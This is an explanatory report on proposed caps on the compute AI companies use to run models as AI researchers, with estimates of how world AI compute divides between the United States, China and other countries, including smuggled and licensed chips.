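# How much of the world's AI compute would lie outside a coalition that capped inference for AI research

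## What a cap on inference for AI research would limit

AI companies produce models, which are programs, by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. They then run the models on similar chips to answer questions, write software or do other work for customers. They also use the models for AI research, where the models write the code for experiments, run them and propose what to try next. A cap on inference for AI research would limit the computing power that a company may use to run models as researchers. The idea comes from a debate, prominent in the United States since the summer of 2026, over whether governments should be able to slow the development of the most advanced models, known in the industry as frontier models.

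### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. These operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), make up nearly all the work of producing and running a model. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a common unit. A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) is its rated speed divided by that of one H100, so a chip rated at three times the H100's speed counts as 3 H100e. AI compute means the total installed capacity of these chips, measured in H100e.

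Training produces a model, and inference is running it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides a model's development and use into three stages. In pre-training, the developer teaches the model to predict text. In post-training, the developer refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In deployment, users send it requests. Inference happens in both deployment and post-training, because the developer has to run the model to obtain the attempts. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output of many runs of an earlier model, o1, and that Elon Musk's company xAI spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Anyone drafting a cap on inference has to decide whether it covers inference used for training.

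### How inference becomes research labour

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model of that time could afterwards use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies at once, each producing about ten words per second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because when developers increase training compute by a factor Z, they typically make the model about √Z times larger, and running one copy then takes about √Z times as much compute. The chips that trained the larger model can therefore run about Z/√Z = √Z times as many copies, so a hundredfold increase in training compute allows about ten times as many copies. For comparison, Eth and Davidson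 estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do any kind of AI software research.

All this assumes that one copy can do the work of one good researcher, which may not be true. The first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson estimate that ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. Similarly, by Ord's arithmetic, if a developer gets its performance by spending 100 times more inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

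The amount of research that a fixed number of chips can support also grows over time. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to run a model of given ability halves about every six months, so the same chips could run about four times as many copies a year later. They conclude that regulators would need to monitor AI capabilities as well as hardware. Research also requires compute for experiments, since testing an idea usually involves training a model. Eth and Davidson treat the limited supply of this compute as one of the two main obstacles to runaway progress.

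The evidence on how far companies have already automated their research is uneven. In a report on the policy options, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, finds good support for rapid gains in software engineering and weaker support for gains in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In one Anthropic test on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for human researchers with a similar time budget, though the comparison involved two people and Anthropic was testing its own products. IFP also notes that Epoch AI, an independent research group, had seen no speed-up in overall capability growth as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own measurements showed its latest models on a steeper trend.

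### The definition, and three limits that differ from it

A company's total compute is C = E + R + T, where E is inference that serves outside customers, R is inference that runs models as AI researchers, and T is the rest, mainly training and experiments. An inference cap limits R. A regulator could set the cap as a number of H100e or as a share of C. The choice matters a good deal for a company that is buying chips quickly, because a cap set as a share of C rises as the company adds chips.

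An external-inference floor requires the company to use at least a fraction f of its compute to serve outside customers, so E ≥ fC. That leaves at most (1 − f)C for research inference (R) and training and experiments (T) combined. The floor therefore caps research inference indirectly, and also limits training and experiments. It may be easier to enforce than a direct cap, because an auditor has to confirm only that real customers received the output, without deciding which internal jobs count as research.

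Existing laws mostly set thresholds on the compute used to train a model, not on inference. Ord lists the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, which uses 10^26 FLOP, as did a Biden administration executive order that has since lapsed. These thresholds determine which models attract scrutiny, but a developer that meets the duties may run the finished model as a researcher on every chip it owns. Ord adds that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below all of these thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference.

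A cap on chip production would limit C. It would restrict customer services as much as research, and its effect would grow only as fast as the missing chips would have arrived. Owners could also still move existing chips from serving customers to research. A ban on using the newest models for research would lower the quality of the AI researchers but leave R uncapped, so a company could still fill all its data centers with copies of last year's model.

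### The proposals of summer 2026

The current discussion began on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduced it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting AI, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

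The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, and the letter contains no mechanism for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers and reported that they wanted only the option of a pause. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. A rough tally relayed by thezvi, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, has 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signing, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft.

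AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ideas a week later. The group, best known for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, calls them tentative and wrote them for domestic American regulation, with international versions to follow. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend 100% of their compute on external inference, leaving none for frontier training. Companies might still get around part of the pause by generating training data in advance, and human engineers would continue to make inference cheaper.

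The next option replaces the pause with a split. In AI Futures Project's example, at least 70% of compute would go to external inference and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results companies publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. The group argues that a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capabilities research by inspection, but that publication would discourage companies from doing capabilities work on the safety share, because their competitors would benefit from it. Publication may also make the safety work less useful, because companies don't want to expose production code, so the group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked. In its modelling, it assumes that the safety work still advances capabilities as much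 as another 5% of compute would, so the split has the same effect as a 90% external-inference floor.

Enforcement would depend on outside auditors with the same access as employees. They would have to watch for companies selling inference to friendly outside firms and buying back the output as training data. The coalition would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

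As an alternative to the split, AI Futures Project suggests that companies use for AI research only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A model completed in January could start work as a researcher in October, and the public would probably have had access to it before then. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with practice. The group projects that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the split at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. This counts in the rule's favour, since the group acknowledges that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time early on, when time is least valuable. The group prefers a fourth regime, a ceiling on risk as estimated by independent assessors (it tentatively suggests 1% existential risk per company per month),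 but this needs more preparation and depends on the assessors' judgement.

IFP would have the government specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds by careful analysis, and act only if a company crosses one. The government would then give the company an incentive to move resources into wider use of existing AI (inference for customers and new applications) or into research that makes further automation safer. The compute would go to much the same uses as in the AI Futures split, but only after a threshold is crossed, and IFP sets no percentages. IFP also accepts that AI might still improve much faster under its version of pacing than it does today. None of its 23 recommendations is a cap; they are preparatory, and include transparency about automated research and technology for verifying how others use their chips.

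### One company under the 70/25/5 split

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1 million H100e. Before any rule, it uses half of them to serve customers and half for capabilities research, and one in five of the research chips runs models as researchers. The company keeps this one-in-five ratio after the rule takes effect.

| Use of compute (H100e) | Before (assumed) | After the split |
|---|---|---|
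| Inference for outside customers | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 250,000 |
| Capabilities research: training and experiments | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Capabilities research: models running as researchers | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Compute for capabilities research falls from 500,000 H100e to 50,000. If the published safety work is worth another 50,000 H100e, as AI Futures Project assumes, the company keeps the equivalent of a fifth of the original amount. It could also run models on all 50,000 H100e instead of a fifth of them, which would only halve its inference for research but leave nothing for experiments.

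A cap of 10,000 H100e on inference alone would reduce the number of AI researchers by as much as in the table, but the company could move the 90,000 chips this frees to training and experiments, which would grow to 490,000. Which rule slows progress more depends on how well extra experiments make up for having fewer AI researchers, and nobody has measured that at this scale.

Both figures change over time. If the company doubles its fleet, 5% of it becomes 100,000 H100e. If the compute needed to run each copy keeps halving every six months, 50,000 H100e will run as many copies after a year as 200,000 would have run at the start. But that rate comes from years of unrestricted research, and an effective cap would presumably lower it.

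### What governments had proposed by December 2026

No government appears to have adopted a cap on inference for AI research, and the nearest American bills stop short of one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (18 November 2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Internal use would seem to include running the model as a researcher, so the Secretary could perhaps cap one company's research inference in an emergency. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a Democratic rewrite of the bill would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. A regulator could use these to learn how much such research goes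 on, but they would not limit it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligent systems and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. That is closer to the 100% option than to a cap. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Congress sitting at the time. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models capable of improving themselves.

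Democrats won both chambers in November, but the president remains opposed. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 and at least 259. The accord that Donald Trump signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary. It consists largely of internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

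### The compute a cap does not reach

Suppose the government of the company in the table adopted the 70/25/5 split, but the government of a second, identical company did not. Each company had been using 500,000 H100e for capabilities research. The split would cut the first company's use to 50,000, so the total would fall by 45%, from 1 million to 550,000. If both governments adopted the split, the total would fall by 90%.

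The states that adopt and enforce a cap form a coalition, and a state that stays out is a holdout. The outside share, s, is the fraction of the world's AI compute that the coalition's cap does not bind. If compute everywhere had the same mix of uses, and the cap cut research by a fraction k wherever it applied, the worldwide cut would be k(1 − s). In the example, k is 0.9 and s is 0.5, so the worldwide cut is 0.45.

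Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the second company's research stays constant. Its government might welcome researchers, customers or investment that the cap had driven away. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could pace AI development alone for about a year, but it also worries about "dark compute", chips that no party to an agreement can monitor. Which chips lie outside the coalition also depends on more than where the data centers are, because a company from one country may own or rent chips in another. A coalition might be able to apply the cap to those chips through the owner or the host country, or it might not be able to apply it through either.

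## How AI compute is counted and how it divides between countries

Estimating the share of AI compute outside the coalition requires a world total and a breakdown by country. Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, most chip designers don't publish how many they sell, and their customers rarely reveal the size of their fleets, so the available figures are estimates. Analysts make them by adding up chip sales, following chips through customs records, compiling lists of known clusters (groups of chips wired together to work on the same job), or adding up the electrical power of data centers. The estimates for the United States agree fairly well, at around three quarters of the world total. They agree much less on China and the smaller countries, which would make up the share outside any American-led coalition.

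### The H100-equivalent

A chip's H100e is based on its rated peak speed in 8-bit operations, which are multiplications and additions on numbers stored in eight binary digits. Epoch AI uses this measure, and the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure, taken from Epoch.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts these as 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled because more of the chips were a newer, faster type.

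Peak speed is an upper limit that a chip reaches only when data arrives as fast as the chip can process it. ChinaTalk points out that memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software all affect how close a real system comes, but uses peak speed for lack of a better measure. Epoch AI has since built an index for inference. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity rose almost twice as much in a year on this index as it did in 8-bit speed. H100e may therefore understate what the newest chips can do when they run AI researchers.

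### Adding up chip sales

Sales figures give the best estimate of the world total. The basic method is to split a designer's AI chip revenue between its chip models, divide each model's share by its price to get the number of chips, multiply that number by the chip's H100e rating, and add up the results across designers. Epoch AI keeps an open database of such estimates, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how it works. Designers don't disclose most of their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' coverage and the press, and its method varies by designer.

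The database covers only the major chip designers. It counts a chip when the designer sells or ships it, which may be months before a data center switches it on. The total may also include chips that their owners have since scrapped. Most importantly, a designer's accounts don't reliably show where a chip ended up, because the buyer may be a server maker in one country building for a customer in another.

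Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total in January 2026 at over 15 million H100e, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power. Researchers at Stanford University later estimated 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a total of about 22 million, because it estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 and that this was roughly 3% of the world's stock. Timing may explain much of the difference, since the stock was growing by more than 25% every three months and an estimate that stops three months earlier would be much lower.

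The 2026 total has to be extrapolated. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 would grow to about 35 million by mid-2026 and about 45 million by October. The 22 million is derived from a rounded figure ("roughly 3%"), so both estimates could be a fifth too high or too low.

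Two other estimates are consistent with them. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast from October 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States has "upwards of thirty million" H100e, though he warned that everyone's numbers are hazy. If the American share is 72%, the figure discussed below, the world total would be at least 42 million. In August, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cited Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centers. If these are physical chips, the average one would equal about 2 H100e, which is plausible for a mix of H100s and newer chips.

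Growth has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which gives the doubling time in its title. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* looked at the compute that chip designers sell each quarter and found growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two results are compatible because the first covers 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in quantity.

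When the stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, half of it is less than nine months old. A country's share can therefore change quickly, and an estimate from two years ago covers only a small part of the chips now running.

### Following chips through customs

Analysts can use customs records to track where AI chips go because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced ones, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's work. Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and the chips then have to cross a border to reach almost any customer. Analysts can follow the shipments from country to country, subtract what each country sends on, and convert the remainder to H100e. Chips that China makes for its own use never cross a border, so analysts add them from production estimates.

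Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, published on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November, uses this method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Applied to a mid-2026 total of 35 million H100e, these shares give roughly 25 million in the United States, 3.5 million in China and a little over 6 million elsewhere.

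China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of its AI compute. Epoch AI puts China's share of chips at about 18% and attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. Together, the two shares imply that the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reproduces Epoch AI's yearly figures, which can be checked against the headline. The table combines them with rough estimates of the compute added worldwide, derived from the totals above by assuming that the stock also grew 2.6 times during 2025.

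| Period | World additions (million H100e) | American share | Added in the United States (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 8.5 | 60–63% | 5.2 |
| 2025 | 13.5 | 72% | 9.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 13.5 | 78% | 10.5 |
| Total | 35.5 | 72% | 25.4 |

The US share of the stock comes out at 72%, as it should if the component figures are right. Epoch AI supplied most of the inputs, so this checks whether the figures are consistent more than whether they are true. The years before 2025 hardly affect the result. If the United States kept taking 78% of new compute, its share of the stock would reach 75% after one more doubling.

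Customs data has its own sources of error. Tariff codes do not separate AI hardware from other electronics, so *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to sort detailed American import codes by whether they serve AI infrastructure. The paper also finds that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and exports of these goods. Some hardware may therefore cross the same border twice, perhaps as parts on the way out and as finished servers on the way back, and counting both crossings would count the same chips twice.

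Smuggling can cause compute counts to assign chips to the wrong country. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A count based on Malaysian records alone would treat more than $3 billion of hardware as still in Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in total through 2025. If the customs count missed all of these chips, including them would move about two percentage points from the "other countries" group to China at the median estimate, and four to five points at the upper end, while the American share would hardly change.

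The explorer also places a chip where it landed, whoever owns it or rents time on it from abroad.

### Lists of known clusters

Before the customs data existed, most comparisons of countries came from lists of clusters, which researchers compile from company announcements, press reports and other public sources. In the dataset of the best-known study of this kind, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%.

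The 75% figure is close to the customs figure, but the list covers only a small part of the world's compute. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a trade newsletter's summary, Epoch AI's documentation says its cluster data covers 10 to 20% of the world's total cluster performance. If the list covers 15% of the total and the United States has 75% of what is on it, the list shows only that the United States has at least 11% of the world's compute. Any higher estimate from the list assumes that the missing clusters are spread across countries in the same way.

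That assumption was probably wrong at the time. By the customs figures, the United States received only 60 to 63% of new compute from 2022 to 2024, well below its 75% share on a list from early 2025. The most likely reason is that American companies announce their largest sites, while smaller installations and those in more secretive countries tend to go unnoticed. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data in a comparison, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound for this reason. But China's share on the list was still 15%, higher than in the customs data. Some of the difference may come from the rise in the American share since then, and some from the handful of large Chinese clusters on the list, since a few large clusters can greatly increase a country's share of a short list. The 75% is best read as a historical figure, though the American share has since risen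 to that level.

### A ranking that probably counted plans

Lists of clusters are less reliable when they combine existing clusters with announced ones. A 2025 ranking of countries lists the United Arab Emirates at over 23 million H100e, which is more than Stanford's later estimate of 17.1 million for the whole world.

The ranking's figure of 23 million H100e for one country also fails other checks. By the customs split, all countries except the United States and China together had about 18% of the world's compute. Even on the higher estimate of 22 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, that is about 4 million, and the ranking's figure is almost six times as large. The figure also implies too much electricity use. In January 2026 the world's AI chips totaled over 15 million H100e and drew over 10 gigawatts, or very roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 23 million H100e would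 need about 15 gigawatts, more than the estimated draw of all the world's AI chips at the time.

Planned sites would explain the discrepancy. The cluster data behind the Federal Reserve's comparison includes projects due as late as 2030 and some with no date. The Federal Reserve charted the planned expansion separately, but anyone who added up every row for a country would get a total made up mostly of machines that haven't been built.

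A few entries would be enough to produce an error this large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that on current trends the leading machine of 2030 will use two million chips and 9 gigawatts, and perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15, so this machine would count as about 20 million H100e. A single campus of several gigawatts, rated as if it were already full of 2030 chips, could account for most of the Emirates' 23 million. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is an inference about how the ranking was compiled. The same error would inflate the total for any country with large plans and few chips.

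### Measuring in gigawatts

The remaining method is to count power. Analysts identify data centers from building permits, utility filings and satellite images, then estimate how much electricity each can draw. To get a figure in H100e, they divide by the power a typical chip needs. Epoch AI's overview of energy use, listed in *AI data centers*, put the power draw of AI compute worldwide at tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to that of New York state.

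Measuring compute by power helps anyone enforcing a cap, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs transmission lines and large cooling equipment that are difficult to hide, while the chips inside can't be seen from outside. But a gigawatt of data-center capacity may hold few AI chips or none, since operators build data centers ahead of the hardware and many sites do ordinary cloud computing. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026. This is a market commentator's own calculation, but even if it is wrong by a factor of two, China's data-center capacity would be a very poor guide to its stock of domestic AI chips.

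The choice of unit also matters among data centers that do run AI. In one forecast, China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100e and 11.5% measured in gigawatts, so a gigawatt in China runs about 40% as many H100e as a gigawatt elsewhere. The two shares are compatible because China's chips do less work for each unit of electricity. Heffernan describes Huawei as making up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together and using far more power.

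If every country except China adopted a cap that cut research by 90%, as in the earlier example, and China's research stayed constant, an outside share of 5% would make the worldwide cut 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. An outside share of 11.5% would make it about 80%. H100e is the better unit for this calculation because research depends on the chips' computing capacity, not their power use. Gigawatts are more useful for estimating how much an inspector might find, or how much room a country has to install better chips if it could get them.

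### Compute inside the United States

A cap would have most of its effect on the American stock, which is about 25 million H100e in mid-2026 on the estimates above. The largest American sites have grown very quickly. The table lists the data centers, all American, that successively held the record for computing power at a single site up to June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

| Date of record | Data center | Computing power (H100e) |
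|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion (Nebraska) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (Tennessee) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, expanded | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle (Indiana) | 300,000 |

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have also held the record for largest site. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the record kept to that pace after New Carlisle, the largest site would have had about 1.6 million H100e by November 2026.

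Even a site of that size would hold only about 5% of American compute. Most sites are smaller, so the country's compute is spread across many more than twenty of them. An auditor who inspected only the few famous campuses would miss most of the country's chips.

Shortages of chips and power limit how fast the stock can grow. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* that chip production had become a binding constraint, because demand had outrun manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. A large data center also needs a grid connection and state and local permits, and either can delay a building that is otherwise ready. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, that much power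 would run some 70 million H100e, more than the world had in late 2026. However, the estimate is second-hand and covers data centers of every kind. It is also a shortfall against what companies would like to build, which is weaker evidence of a limit than cancelled sites would be.

Heffernan adds that China brought online more than eight times as much new generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He thinks the US government could close much of the gap through its influence over permitting, grid connections and nuclear plant financing. Local opposition to data centers works against this. Satariano and colleagues describe protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water use and environmental damage, and a national movement that had made data centers a major issue before the midterm elections.

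A shortage of chips would slow everyone, and the richest buyers, most of them American, may well end up with a larger share. A shortage of power at American sites while chips were still available would give companies a reason to install chips abroad, and the share of the world's compute located in the United States would shrink. There was no sign of this by the middle of 2026, when the American share of new compute was the highest in Epoch AI's series. But customs records include a chip only once it has shipped, so they would show such a shift only after companies had committed to the foreign sites.

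## How much AI compute China has

China had about 10% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, according to the customs count. That is the largest national stock after the American one, and the largest that an American-led cap might fail to reach. Chinese companies get chips by importing those that US export rules allow, buying from Chinese designers, and buying smuggled ones. They also rent chips in other countries, where other governments have jurisdiction over them.

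### The parts of the stock

The most detailed public count of China's AI compute is ChinaTalk's, from April 2026. It adds up purchases from each chipmaker, and its author would be "shocked" if the total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

| Source of chips in China | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
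| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Total | 1,816,000 | |

US export controls changed which AI chips China could legally import. Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, then one of the best AI chips, and they bought about 198,000. The United States then restricted exports of chips based on their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed, and sold about 237,000 of them in a year. After the US tightened the limits on speed in October 2023, Nvidia offered the much slower H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US stopped the sales in April 2025. That was about six times the number of A800s and H800s, but only about 1.4 times their total compute.

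The H20 is better at inference than you would expect from its H100e rating, because its memory is unusually fast. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than the H100 at serving a model to users. If each H20 counted as one H100 for running AI researchers, the total in the table would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million. China's share of the world's compute would rise by a smaller proportion, since the newest chips elsewhere also do better on an inference measure than in H100e.

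Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the compute from Chinese designers, with about 1.25 million chips rated at 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 much weaker chips, which add only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin add about 96,000 between them, and five smaller firms add under 40,000. Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, which found processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea.

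An official Chinese figure roughly matches ChinaTalk's total. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Officials may count differently, though, and may leave out smuggled chips.

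### Why estimates range from 5% to 10%

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from just over 5% to about 10%. They differ mostly because they count different chips. The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimated what mainland Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. It covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. The high figure comes from Epoch AI's customs count, which runs to June 2026 and includes chips from all Chinese designers.

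Adding the missing chips to the low figure closes most of the gap. The table uses a world total of 22 million H100e for the end of 2025.

| Chips in China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, bought legally | 1,200,000 | 5.5% |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 0.9% |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 3.0% |
| Total | 2,060,000 | 9.4% |

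The two estimates therefore seem to cover much the same stock. The match suggests that the customs count includes most of the smuggled chips, which is plausible because a server that leaves one country unrecorded can still appear in China's import records. If the count misses them, China's real share is nearer 12%. The customs count's later date is unlikely to explain the difference, since the American share of new compute was rising in the first half of 2026.

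The stock has grown since then. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, relays an IFP estimate that China now has access to 4.6 million H100e, of which about 1 million are rented abroad and 3.6 million are in the country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from late November 2026, implies that nearly 5 million are in the country, since it puts rented chips at about 1.2 million H100e and a fifth of China's supply. The two estimates place between 8% and 10% of the world total of 45 to 50 million in China.

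### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the least certain part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China in breach of US export rules by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts from the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Most of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, and arrived at about 530,000 H100e. The second estimate multiplies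 the number of vendors in China by the chips each sells in a year and adds an allowance for buyers who import directly, which gives about 700,000.

The estimate of smuggled compute depends largely on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those may be poor guides to chip smuggling. The $3.2 billion mismatch that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is a useful separate check. If the missing servers cost the same per H100e as those in the Supermicro case, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100e for $2.5 billion, the mismatch would represent about 180,000 H100e. That one route would account for over a quarter of the median estimate, although some of the servers may have held no restricted chips. Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found 56 restricted Nvidia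 chips in six months of Chinese university purchases and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Its findings are good evidence that smuggling continues but say little about its scale, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

### Export licences and the H200

Legal imports could have greatly changed these totals in 2026. The US had barred sales to China of the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Huawei is expected to produce about 0.9 million H100e in 2026, so H200s would have made up most of China's new compute in that scenario.

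President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

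In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was probably the Chinese government, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips and had introduced its own import licences. The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

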